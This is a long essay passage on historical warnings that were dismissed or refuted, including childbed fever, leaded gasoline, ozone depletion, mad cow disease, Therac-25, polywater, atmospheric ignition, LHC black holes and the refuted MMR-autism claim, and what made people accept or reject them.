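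Klein refused to extend Semmelweis's appointment in 1849. In *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant*, Jadraque and Carter (2017) conclude that his successor, Braun, probably kept the handwashing while attacking the theory behind it. This contradicts the popular legend that the hospital stopped the washing and let the women die. They calculated that from April 1849 through 1853 the doctors' clinic had only 66 more deaths than it would have had at Semmelweis's rate, whereas a return to the 1846 rate would have meant about 2,200 more. Lynøe and colleagues are more critical of Braun. They think the staff washed only half-heartedly, and they report that the death rate rose to 9.1 percent in 1854, just after Jadraque and Carter's figures end.

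Based on the table above, most of the benefit seems to have lasted. From 1848 through 1859, the doctors' clinic had about 5 more deaths per 1,000 births than the midwives' clinic, down from 56 more at one time. If the old gap had persisted, roughly 2,500 more women would have died in the doctors' clinic.

Semmelweis's personality, which the legend also blames, explains little of the original rejection. The James Lind Library describes him as dogmatic and "intolerant to the point of paranoia", and he attacked his critics bitterly in the book he published in 1860. But they had turned against him more than ten years earlier. Jadraque and Carter quote a friend from his Vienna years who remembered him as "a jolly companion", and they date the first signs of his mental illness to the late 1850s. Philosophers also disagree about how well he reasoned. Dana Tulodziecki argues in *Shattering the Myth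 of Semmelweis* that he reasoned less well than most accounts suppose, which would make the rejection less puzzling, but Kadar and Croft think she misunderstands how his theory developed.

Doctors probably rejected the theory mainly because it lacked a mechanism, which was also the main reason it sounded strange. But accepting it also meant admitting that doctors had killed thousands of their own patients, and Klein was in a power struggle with younger professors, who used his assistant's success against him. Hospitals did not make antisepsis routine in childbirth until the 1880s, more than thirty years after the Vienna results. They learned it from the British surgeon Joseph Lister, who had not heard of Semmelweis when he developed his method. Many doctors had adopted the washing without accepting the theory, so it is hard to say how many deaths the delay caused.

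### Leaded gasoline

In 1921 researchers under Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. The next year William Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from exhaust would hang over busy streets and be a "serious menace to the public health". When the Surgeon General asked about this, Midgley replied that the company had given the question "very serious consideration", although it had no experimental data. He expected lead to be undetectable on the average street. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, present this as part of a pattern of companies answering early warnings with confident assurances and little or no evidence.

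Physicians had recognized lead poisoning since Roman times, so the warning about lead was not very strange. But people found it hard to believe that so little lead could harm someone who felt well.

In 1923 and 1924, workers exposed to larger amounts of the additive while making it began to hallucinate and swat at imaginary insects, and some died in straitjackets. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, counts 13 to 15 deaths, while Kovarik's (2005) figures for the three plants in *Ethyl* add up to at least 19. A supervisor at one plant suggested that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". Midgley poured the liquid over his hands in front of reporters, inhaled its fumes for a minute, and blamed the deaths on careless workers.

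In May 1925 the Surgeon General held a one-day conference on whether leaded gasoline was safe for the public. Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly all gasoline would contain lead before the public noticed. The companies replied that nobody had shown any harm to the public, and Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God". The companies also claimed there was no alternative, but Kovarik shows from company papers that they knew of several. Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on gasoline mixed with 30 percent alcohol, and had praised the fuel there.

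A committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to keep investigating. The government didn't, and for the next forty years the companies that sold the additive paid for nearly all the research on it.

Most of that money went to Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist and the Ethyl Corporation's medical director. He found lead in factory workers who never handled the additive, and later in villagers in rural Mexico, and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. But those workers breathed the same factory air as the ones who did handle it, and the villagers ate from lead-glazed dishes.

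Clair Patterson, a geochemist at Caltech, discovered the mistake by accident. To calculate the age of the Earth, he had to measure tiny amounts of lead in a meteorite, but lead from his surroundings kept contaminating his samples. He built an extremely clean laboratory and began to trace where the lead came from. According to Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out*, he and his colleagues found that the ocean off California held much more lead at the surface than at depth. They also found lead in snow high on Mount Lassen. Its mix of isotopes (forms of an element that differ in weight) matched that of lead in the air of Los Angeles, 500 miles away, and in gasoline from San Diego, but not that of lead in prehistoric sediments.

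In 1965 Patterson published his conclusion that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult", with as much as 100 times the lead of preindustrial people. Needleman and Gee give the figure as 600 times. This warning was much stranger than the one in 1922 because it meant that people with lead levels doctors considered normal were being poisoned. It also came from a geochemist. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper before publication, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the field but recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it.

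Patterson lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and some Caltech trustees tried to have him fired. Part of the evidence for this is a letter he wrote to Needleman, whose studies of lead in children the industry also attacked, so neither man was a neutral witness. But later measurements of Arctic ice and deep-sea sediments confirmed Patterson's findings.

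A new technology helped remove lead from gasoline. In 1970 General Motors decided to fit its cars with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust using platinum that lead would ruin. The Environmental Protection Agency, citing health, ordered a gradual reduction of lead in gasoline in 1973, and a federal appeals court upheld the order in 1976. By 1986 gasoline contained 98 percent less lead than in 1970. The average lead level in young children's blood fell from 16.5 micrograms per deciliter in the mid-1970s to 3.6 in 1996.

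The first order came fifty-one years after Clark's letter. The Nation (2000) estimated that gasoline exposed about 68 million young American children to toxic levels of lead between 1927 and 1987. That total depends on the threshold for toxicity, which health officials have repeatedly lowered. In 1979 Needleman and his colleagues found that children with more lead in their baby teeth had lower IQ scores.

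Commercial interest accounts for most of this delay. In 1923 Midgley calculated that the additive could earn about $36 million a year, and the companies later controlled the research that might have stopped it. Strangeness mattered mainly after 1965, when Kehoe could use it to dismiss Patterson without repeating his measurements.

### Spray cans and the ozone layer

Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans for decades because they do not burn, poison people or react with much. The British chemist James Lovelock measured traces of them over the Atlantic and wrote in 1973 that they posed "no conceivable hazard".

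In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in the journal *Nature* that this stability was the danger. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. Each atom then takes part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

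The first reaction destroys a molecule of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light, and the second frees the chlorine atom to do it again. One atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

The chemistry was ordinary, but the conclusion that deodorant sprays could cause skin cancer by damaging the ozone layer sounded absurd. The chairman of DuPont, the largest manufacturer, reportedly called it "a science fiction tale", and an aerosol trade magazine suggested that Rowland might be working for the Soviet secret police. The manufacturers also had a serious argument, because nobody had yet observed any ozone loss and the predictions rested on laboratory measurements and computer models that kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 7 percent in 1976, more than 16 percent in 1979, and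 only 2 to 4 percent in 1984.

Scientists and governments did not simply dismiss the warning, though. The academy found the basic theory sound in 1976, and the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but production for other uses continued to grow.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station in October had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1960s. A NASA satellite had also recorded the drop, but its data-processing program flagged very low readings as probable errors because nobody had ever seen such values. NASA's scientists had noticed how many readings were flagged and were still checking them when Farman's paper appeared, contrary to a popular story that the program threw the readings away. Flagging strange data was a sensible way to screen them, but people still had to check what was flagged.

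No model had predicted the ozone hole. Molina and Rowland were right about the danger and its cause, but they had missed the reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds in the polar winter, which make chlorine far more destructive than they had calculated.

In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The following March, DuPont's chairman told US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. About three weeks later, after an international panel reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere as well as Antarctica, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

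The treaty therefore came thirteen years after the warning. CFCs last for fifty to a hundred years in the atmosphere, so much of what companies released during the delay is still there. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone over Antarctica would not recover to its 1980 level until about 2066. Commercial interest and real scientific uncertainty caused most of the delay. Ridicule made life unpleasant for Rowland but did not stop other scientists from checking his work.

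### Mad cow disease

One of the two strange claims in the case of mad cow disease was that a protein could be infectious. In 1982 Stanley Prusiner, an American neurologist, argued that a protein alone causes scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep, and he named such proteins prions. Every infectious agent then known, from bacteria to the smallest viruses, carried genes that let it make copies of itself. A prion has no genes and is a misfolded version of a protein already in the brain. It makes the normal copies it touches misfold in the same way.

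In the 1960s Tikvah Alper and her colleagues in London had already found that the scrapie agent survived doses of radiation that should have destroyed any genes. Many virologists still expected to find a hidden virus, and in 1986 the magazine *Discover* published a profile that questioned whether Prusiner was more interested in fame than in science. Prusiner won the Nobel Prize in 1997.

The other claim was that people could catch a brain disease from beef. In November 1986 British government scientists identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which spread through cattle feed that contained the remains of other cattle. In 1990 Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at the University of Leeds, warned that BSE might kill large numbers of people and called for the slaughter of infected herds. A parliamentary committee accused him of drawing sensational conclusions from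 incomplete evidence.

Officials had a respectable reason to doubt the warning that BSE could infect people. People had eaten sheep with scrapie for more than two hundred years without any sign of harm, and most experts thought that BSE was scrapie in a new host. They were arguing from a base rate, but their reference class contained a single disease. In May 1990 a pet cat died of a similar brain disease, which veterinarians had not seen in cats before. This suggested that BSE could infect species that scrapie did not, and that scrapie was a poor guide to its risks.

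A government working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood had reported in 1989 that BSE was "most unlikely" to affect human health, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance but rarely mentioned the warning. The same month the cat died, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras.

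Meanwhile, as precautions, the government banned cattle feed made from cattle and sheep in 1988 and the sale of the riskiest organs, including the brain and spinal cord, as human food in 1989. On March 20, 1996, the government announced that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that the most likely cause was BSE.

The official inquiry, which reported in 2000, concluded that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials had believed the risk was remote, and they ran a campaign of reassurance because they were so anxious to prevent an alarmist reaction. The inquiry called this campaign a mistake. The disease has killed 178 people in Britain. Many of them probably caught it in the 1980s, before Lacey spoke out, so the reassurance cannot account for all the deaths. Lacey was right that people could catch the disease, but he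 greatly overestimated how many would.

The strangeness of prions slowed the science more than it shaped policy, because officials could have worried about beef without knowing what the infectious agent was. Fear of a panic that would ruin the beef trade had more influence on policy. Lacey's alarming predictions also made him easier to dismiss and shifted attention from whether people could catch the disease to whether he was exaggerating.

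### The machine that could not overdose anyone

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Most later accounts rely on an investigation of the accidents that two computer scientists, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, published in 1993.

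The patients gave the first warnings. In June 1985 a woman in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the radiation therapy machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was not possible. She had probably received 15,000 to 20,000 rads; a normal treatment is about 200. The hospital's physicist asked the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it out. AECL's engineers answered three days later that it could not.

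After a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed burns, AECL wrote to the hospital that neither a malfunction nor operator error could have caused them. Its confidence came partly from a safety analysis that left out software errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. AECL also told users that it knew of no other overdoses, although it already had reports of some.

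In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor back and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The manual did not explain it, and the operator was used to harmless faults, so she pressed the key to continue. The patient felt something like an electric shock, and then another as he tried to get up. AECL's engineers tested the machine, could not reproduce the fault, and suggested that he had received a real electric shock. An independent engineering firm found no electrical problem, and the hospital put the machine back into use.

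Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator was treating another patient when it happened again. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of use and worked with the operator until they could produce "Malfunction 54" at will. If she finished her correction within about eight seconds, part of the program missed it, and the machine fired the powerful beam it used to make X-rays without the metal target that should have been in the way. AECL's engineers had not reproduced the fault because they typed more slowly than an experienced operator.

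Ten months had passed since the woman in Marietta complained. AECL did not install an independent hardware safeguard until 1987, after a different software error gave another patient in Yakima a fatal overdose. At least three patients died from their overdoses.

The warnings came from ordinary patients with visible burns, and they seemed strange only because they contradicted what the manufacturer, AECL, had told everyone about the machine. AECL had a commercial reason to defend its product, but hospital staff who had no such reason also believed its account. People dismissed the warnings mainly because they were strange and had no known mechanism. One physicist and one operator found the mechanism within days by trying to reproduce the fault.

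### What the five cases share

The table gives a rough judgment of how much each reason contributed to the dismissal.

| Case | Strangeness | Commercial interest | Missing mechanism | Manner of the person warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childbed fever | Some | Little | Much | Little |
| Leaded gasoline | Little before 1965, some after | Much | Little | Little |
| Ozone layer | Some | Much | Little | Little |
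| Mad cow disease | Some | Much | Some | Some |
| Therac-25 | Much | Some | Much | Little |

In all five cases the cause seemed too small for its effect. Critics could not believe that a trace of matter under a fingernail, a few grams of lead in a gallon of gasoline or a quickly typed correction could do so much harm. This resembles what Tversky and Kahneman called representativeness, in which people expect a cause to look like its effect. But none of the warnings contradicted a deep regularity such as the conservation of energy. The prion warning came closest, but it contradicted only a generalization from the infectious agents biologists had already found.

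People who dismissed the warnings also tended to treat a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. Midgley had no data on lead in the streets, and AECL's engineers had merely failed to reproduce a fault. They were often best placed to investigate, and would have been responsible for any harm they found. Investigating usually took little effort compared with the harm at stake. If a warning is worth investigating when the probability of harm times its size exceeds the effort required (p × H > C), most of these were worth investigating even for somebody who thought them very unlikely to be true.

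Several people who gave these warnings were wrong about something important, but critics who found such a mistake had not disproved the danger. Semmelweis insisted on a single cause, Lacey predicted far too many deaths, and Henderson told reporters in 1924 that one faulty car could drive passersby on Fifth Avenue mad.

These five cases were chosen because they proved true, so they cannot show how often strange warnings are true. Meteorites, child abuse and the airborne spread of Covid-19 are on many similar lists for the same reason. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of such histories, acknowledges that most of its cases are warnings people wrongly ignored. False alarms can also involve a tiny cause, a company's denials and a scientist whom everyone laughs at.

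## Which strange warnings turned out to be false?

People have warned that a new kind of water might turn the oceans into more of itself, that an atomic bomb might set the air on fire, that a physics experiment might swallow the Earth, that a vaccine causes autism, and that mobile phones cause brain cancer. Later evidence debunked the first four warnings and left very little support for the one about phones. As with Semmelweis and the others, money, a missing mechanism and the manner of the person giving the warning all affected how people reacted. For these warnings, it also matters how people found out that the danger wasn't real and what harm came from believing in it.

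### Water that might convert the oceans

In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, a chemist in the Soviet town of Kostroma, condensed water vapor in a hair-thin glass tube. A few weeks later the liquid had separated into two parts. Boris Deryagin, who directed a leading institute in Moscow, took over the research. His team reported that the denser liquid froze at about −40°F and boiled near 400°F, and he came to believe it was the most stable form of water. In June 1969 Ellis Lippincott, an American expert on identifying substances from their spectra, and his colleagues reported that the liquid's spectrum matched no known substance. They proposed that its molecules had linked into a honeycomb, and called it polywater.

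If polywater really was more stable than ordinary water, a drop of it might convert any water it touched. In October 1969 the physicist Frank Donahoe wrote to the journal *Nature* that it was "the most dangerous material on earth", according to Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020). He wanted researchers to treat it like a deadly virus until someone had established it was safe. He thought this was urgent because once polywater had spread through the soil "it will be too late to do anything", as quoted in Atlas Obscura's *Polywater, the Soviet Scientific Secret That Made the World Gulp*.

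Donahoe's warning about polywater sounded like Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, in which a substance called ice-nine freezes all the water it meets. *Polywater* (Manning, Adams and colleagues, 1972), a review for the Canadian government, listed his letter among the "science-fiction stories" that serious journals had published. Lippincott thought the danger slight, according to Time's *Unnatural Water*. But Donahoe reasoned correctly from what Deryagin and Lippincott had reported, and he asked only for careful handling, which would have taken little effort.

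Researchers made polywater in tubes of glass or quartz, which consist mainly of silica. The best reply to the warning was the chemist Joel Hildebrand's point that water and silica had been in contact for millions of years. If silica could turn water into polywater, and polywater could convert the rest, there should be no ordinary water left. This was a good reason to doubt both the danger and the existence of polywater.

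Chemical analysis settled the question. Denis Rousseau, a scientist at Bell Labs, found his samples full of sodium and other impurities. After a game of handball, he wrung out his T-shirt and found that the sweat's spectrum matched polywater's. Manning and colleagues tried to make polywater in bulk and concluded that their product was mainly silicic acid dissolved from the glass. Deryagin conceded in 1973. His group had found silicon or other impurities in even its cleanest samples, according to Physics Today's *Anomalous water*.

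Belief in polywater led researchers to spend several years and millions of dollars on it, but nobody was hurt. Most of the money went to investigating the discovery, and very little to Donahoe's warning.

### A bomb that might burn the air

The fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere came from the people building it. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release heat and cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who later led the theorists at Los Alamos, said in a 1982 interview that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

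J. Robert Oppenheimer nevertheless took a train to Michigan to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, another senior physicist on the project, at Compton's vacation home. According to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Bethe had estimated that the bomb would not make the air hot or dense enough to ignite, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. In an interview reproduced in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe credits Emil Konopinski, whom Teller had asked to work on the question, with answering it.

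Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a secret report in 1946, the year after the first test. A fire spreads only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. In the air, hot electrons lose energy by giving off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. So the three men calculated a safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

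A nuclear fire in the air would go out if the safety factor was above 1. The report made the danger as large as possible by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch and that every reaction releases the most energy possible. Even so, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, and it reached that value at more than 100 billion degrees, while a real bomb heats the air to only a few million. The report still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and nobody had done the experiments.

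In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, who took the measurements, recalled that nobody told him directly why the government wanted them. He and his colleagues found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1979 two physicists at another weapons laboratory calculated that the oceans could ignite only if they contained twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they do. Ignition would also take a bomb of 20 million megatons, about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

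The warning that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire was as strange as the one about polywater, but hardly anybody dismissed it without checking. It came from respected colleagues and proposed a mechanism that others could test by calculation, which a few people did in a short time. Some of the physicists did joke about it, and just before the Trinity test Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite.

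### Black holes under Geneva

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the machine in which the European laboratory CERN smashes protons together. They alleged that the collisions could destroy the Earth by creating a tiny black hole, a magnetic monopole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

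The judge dismissed the case that September because her court had no jurisdiction. *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2008) describes the government's evidence that it had paid less than 10 percent of the construction cost and had no say in running the machine. In 2010 an appeals court ruled that Wagner had not shown a "credible threat of harm" (Symmetry, *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court*, 2010). Johnson's law review article *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that jurisdictional hurdles had kept every such lawsuit from being decided on the merits.

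Physicists did examine the merits. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, relied mainly on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that constantly strike the Earth. A cosmic ray with an energy of at least 10¹⁷ electronvolts produces a collision at least as violent as any in the LHC. Multiplying the rate at which these rays arrive by the area and age of the Earth gives the number that have struck so far:

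5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per cm² per second × 5 × 10¹⁸ cm² × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ≈ 3 × 10²²

The LHC's two main detectors would together record about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions. Cosmic rays hitting the Earth have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programs without destroying it.

The cosmic-ray argument has a gap. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one made by two protons colliding head-on might stay. Ellis and colleagues replied that most such black holes would carry an electric charge, which would stop them inside the Earth or the Sun. For neutral black holes, they used a study by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who looked for objects dense enough to stop those too and found eight white dwarfs, the compact remnants of burned-out stars, with suitable masses, ages and magnetic fields. If cosmic rays made dangerous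 black holes, those stars should not have survived.

The survival of white dwarfs is also better evidence than the survival of the Earth, because people could have observed that white dwarfs were missing. If cosmic rays had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to observe it.

CERN's earlier safety report, from 2003, had relied instead on the theory that small black holes evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which nobody has ever detected. In 2004 William Unruh, a leading authority on this radiation, wrote with a colleague that its existence "remains an open question". When critics of the LHC cited him, he told the New York Times that physics would "really, really have to be weird" for black holes not to evaporate. Johnson objects that weird is not the same as impossible. But weirdness was fairly strong evidence here, because Unruh meant a conflict with well-tested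 physics. CERN was still right to find an argument that didn't depend on evaporation.

Johnson's more serious complaint is that the claims of safety grew as they moved up the organization. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance". Ellis and colleagues wrote that black holes "present no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee then described their report as excluding any possibility of danger. But no conclusion can be more certain than the argument for it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about the LHC in 2010 with a formula:

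P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is right) × P(right) + P(disaster if it is wrong) × P(wrong)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in a million. The overall risk is then about 1 in a billion, even if the argument rules out disaster completely when it is right.

CERN's scientists also treated critics differently according to how the critics presented themselves. Otto Rössler, a German pioneer of chaos theory, put three smiley faces in a 2007 paper on the danger, and in a paper the next year he calculated that the Earth might last only about five years after the first full-energy collisions. CERN's scientists never formally answered him, although CERN asked a physicist at another institute to comment. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist who wrote politely and praised the work he was criticizing, got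 a reply from Giddings and Mangano within nineteen days, though Johnson notes that it addressed only one of his two main arguments.

The LHC has operated at close to its full energy since 2015, so Rössler's date has passed. That is only weak evidence against his warning, because Giddings and Mangano calculated that in some theories a stable black hole would need at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth. The main evidence is still that white dwarfs and neutron stars have survived cosmic-ray collisions that should have produced the same kind of black hole. The warning took up some lawyers' time and frightened some people, but it did not stop the experiment.

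### A vaccine and autism

In February 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and twelve co-authors described, in the medical journal *The Lancet*, twelve children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, mostly autism. Parents or a doctor had linked the first symptoms in eight of the children to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The paper said it had not proved a connection, but Wakefield told reporters he favored giving the three vaccines separately.

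The warning that the vaccine caused autism did not sound strange. Vaccines sometimes have side effects, and the claim came from a doctor at a London teaching hospital in a famous journal. But the evidence was almost worthless. Most British children received the vaccine early in their second year, when parents often first notice signs of autism. Suppose that 540,000 children a year received it, that one in 200 was autistic, and that the first signs appeared evenly over the following year. About fifty children a year would then show them within a week of the injection by chance alone. Stories like those in the paper would therefore exist whether or not the vaccine caused autism.

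Researchers tested whether the MMR vaccine causes autism by comparing vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones. In 2002, Kreesten Madsen and colleagues compared the two groups among all 537,303 children born in Denmark from 1991 through 1998. The autism rate among vaccinated children was 0.92 times the rate among the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.68 to 1.24. In 2019, another Danish team, led by Anders Hviid, followed 657,461 children, of whom 6,517 developed autism, and found a ratio of 0.93 with a narrower interval of 0.85 to 1.02. An American study of about 95,000 children found no added risk even among those with an autistic older brother or sister. In Yokohama, Japan, autism diagnoses continued to rise after doctors stopped giving MMR in 1993.

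In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer reported that Wakefield had been working for lawyers who planned to sue the vaccine's manufacturers. Ten of the paper's thirteen authors withdrew its interpretation that year. Deer later found that the lawyers had paid Wakefield more than £400,000. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found in January 2010 that Wakefield had acted dishonestly. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in February, and the council struck him off the medical register in May. Deer also compared the paper with the children's records and found that it had misreported them. Some of the children had shown signs of developmental problems before they were vaccinated, and some were not autistic.

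MMR vaccination among two-year-olds in England fell from about 92 percent in the mid-1990s to about 80 percent in 2003–04. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008. An outbreak around Swansea in 2012 and 2013 caused about 1,200 reported cases and one death. The false belief that HIV does not cause AIDS did much more damage in South Africa.

The claim that vaccines cause autism has persisted despite being refuted. In November 2025, on the instructions of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website to state that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim, because studies had not ruled out a link with infant vaccines. No study can rule out every possible effect, so by that standard nobody could ever call a vaccine safe. In December, the World Health Organization's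 vaccine safety committee reviewed research published since 2010 and reaffirmed that vaccines do not cause autism. In January 2026, the CDC shortened its list of vaccines recommended for all children but kept MMR on it.

The United States had more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, the most in over thirty years, and three people died, none of them vaccinated. Wakefield's paper was only one of many reasons people had refused the vaccine.

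In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner don't count MMR as a regulatory false positive because no government restricted the vaccine. That makes sense for judging regulators, but the harm came from parents acting on the warning themselves.

### Mobile phones and brain cancer

In 1993 a Florida man, David Reynard, told a national television audience that a mobile phone had caused his wife's fatal brain tumor. The idea was not very strange, since phones give off radiation and people hold them against their heads, but it lacked a known mechanism. X-rays can cause cancer by breaking chemical bonds, but the energy in a single packet of a phone's radio waves is hundreds of thousands of times too small to do that. The history of childbed fever shows that the lack of a known mechanism is a reason for doubt but doesn't prove that there is no effect.

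Whether mobile phones cause brain tumors stayed uncertain for decades because these tumors are rare and may take many years to develop. Hansen and Tickner classified phones as a case where "the jury is still out". Most of the reviews they consulted had found no sign of harm from less than ten years of use, but a few small studies of longer use had found more tumors on the side of the head where people held the phone. Much of the research had covered older analog phones.

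Interphone, the largest early study, compared people with brain tumors and healthy people in thirteen countries. In 2010 its researchers reported that regular phone users were about 19 percent less likely to have a glioma, a common type of brain tumor, but that the tenth of users with the most hours on the phone were 40 percent more likely to have one. Phones almost certainly don't prevent cancer, so the apparent protection was a sign of bias in the study. Participants also estimated their own past phone use, which people with a tumor may remember differently. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the radio waves from phones as "possibly carcinogenic".

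In 2024 Ken Karipidis and colleagues published a review of 63 studies, commissioned by the World Health Organization. They found that mobile phone users were 1.01 times as likely as other people to develop glioma, with a confidence interval of 0.89 to 1.13, and that the risk did not rise after ten years or more of use. They rated their confidence in this result as moderate. A companion review of animal experiments in 2025 found strong evidence that radio waves cause tumors in male rats. But the best-known of those experiments exposed the animals' whole bodies for nine hours a day over two years, and the exposed males lived longer than the unexposed ones.

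The warning that ordinary phone use causes brain cancer is very probably false, although researchers can't exclude a small risk for extremely heavy users. Belief in it led to a good deal of research spending and worry, though most people who worried kept using their phones.

### Railway madness and the end of the world

In the 1860s and 1870s, British newspapers reported that the jolting and speed of trains were driving passengers insane. Doctors speculated in medical journals that many people had a hidden "railway madness" that might break out during a journey, and by-laws required insane passengers to travel in separate compartments. Experts supported the claim, and it had a half-plausible mechanism. As far as the record shows, no decisive study refuted it. Millions of people rode trains without going mad, and doctors lost interest.

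Prophecies that give a date for the end of the world are easier to check. William Miller, an American preacher, drew tens of thousands of followers, many of whom expected Christ to return on October 22, 1844. The broadcaster Harold Camping announced Judgment Day for May 21, 2011, and some of his listeners spent their savings advertising it. The worst case was in southern Africa in 1856 and 1857, when a young Xhosa woman named Nongqawuse prophesied that the dead would rise and drive out the British if her people destroyed their cattle and crops. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and some 40,000 people starved.

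Every prophecy that the world would end on a date now past was wrong, but we could hardly have seen anything else, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. The better reason to dismiss these prophecies is that a prophet would be just as confident if he were wrong, so his confidence has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change the listener's prior odds. Those odds are tiny for any particular day, since humans have survived more than 100 million days.

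Dismissing Miller's warning is a good use of the weirdness heuristic, because nothing about the claim is left to examine. The same reasoning doesn't apply to every warning of a worldwide disaster. The physicists who worried about the atmosphere named a reaction that others could calculate and measure, while Miller offered only his reading of the Bible.

### Dismissed or refuted

| Warning | How scientists first reacted | What showed it was false | What belief cost |
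|---|---|---|---|
| Polywater | Many called it science fiction | Chemical analysis | Research time and money |
| Burning atmosphere | Took it seriously | Calculation, then measurement | A few people's time |
| Black holes | Mocked or ignored some critics, but studied the question | Cosmic rays and white dwarfs | Lawsuits and worry |
| MMR and autism | Most doubted it, some publicly supported it | Studies of over a million children | Measles outbreaks and deaths |
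| Phones and brain cancer | Thought it unlikely but possible | Decades of studies of users | Research money and worry |

Researchers eventually refuted or nearly refuted all five warnings, but many people had dismissed the ones about polywater and black holes long before that because they sounded ridiculous. These people were right, and they felt as sure as the chemists who had done the analysis. But they probably felt much the same as the Havana doctors who laughed at Finlay's claim that mosquitoes spread yellow fever, which was true. People who haven't looked into a claim can't tell from their own confidence whether they are right to dismiss it.

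Expert confidence is only a little easier to interpret. Bethe immediately rejected the idea that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and Robert Kehoe was just as sure that Clair Patterson was wrong about lead. But Bethe, unlike Kehoe, had checked the claim he was rejecting. He could point to the faulty assumptions in Teller's calculations, and other physicists could check his objections.

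The heuristic also would not have protected people from the most harmful of the five warnings, the claim about MMR, because it sounded like ordinary medicine. It would have led them to reject the warnings about polywater, a burning atmosphere and black holes, but those did little harm anyway. False warnings that sound ordinary may tend to do more harm, because people are less likely to act on ones that sound absurd. Five selected cases can't establish this, though, and there are exceptions, such as the Xhosa, who killed their cattle on the word of a prophet.

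### When nothing happens because somebody acted

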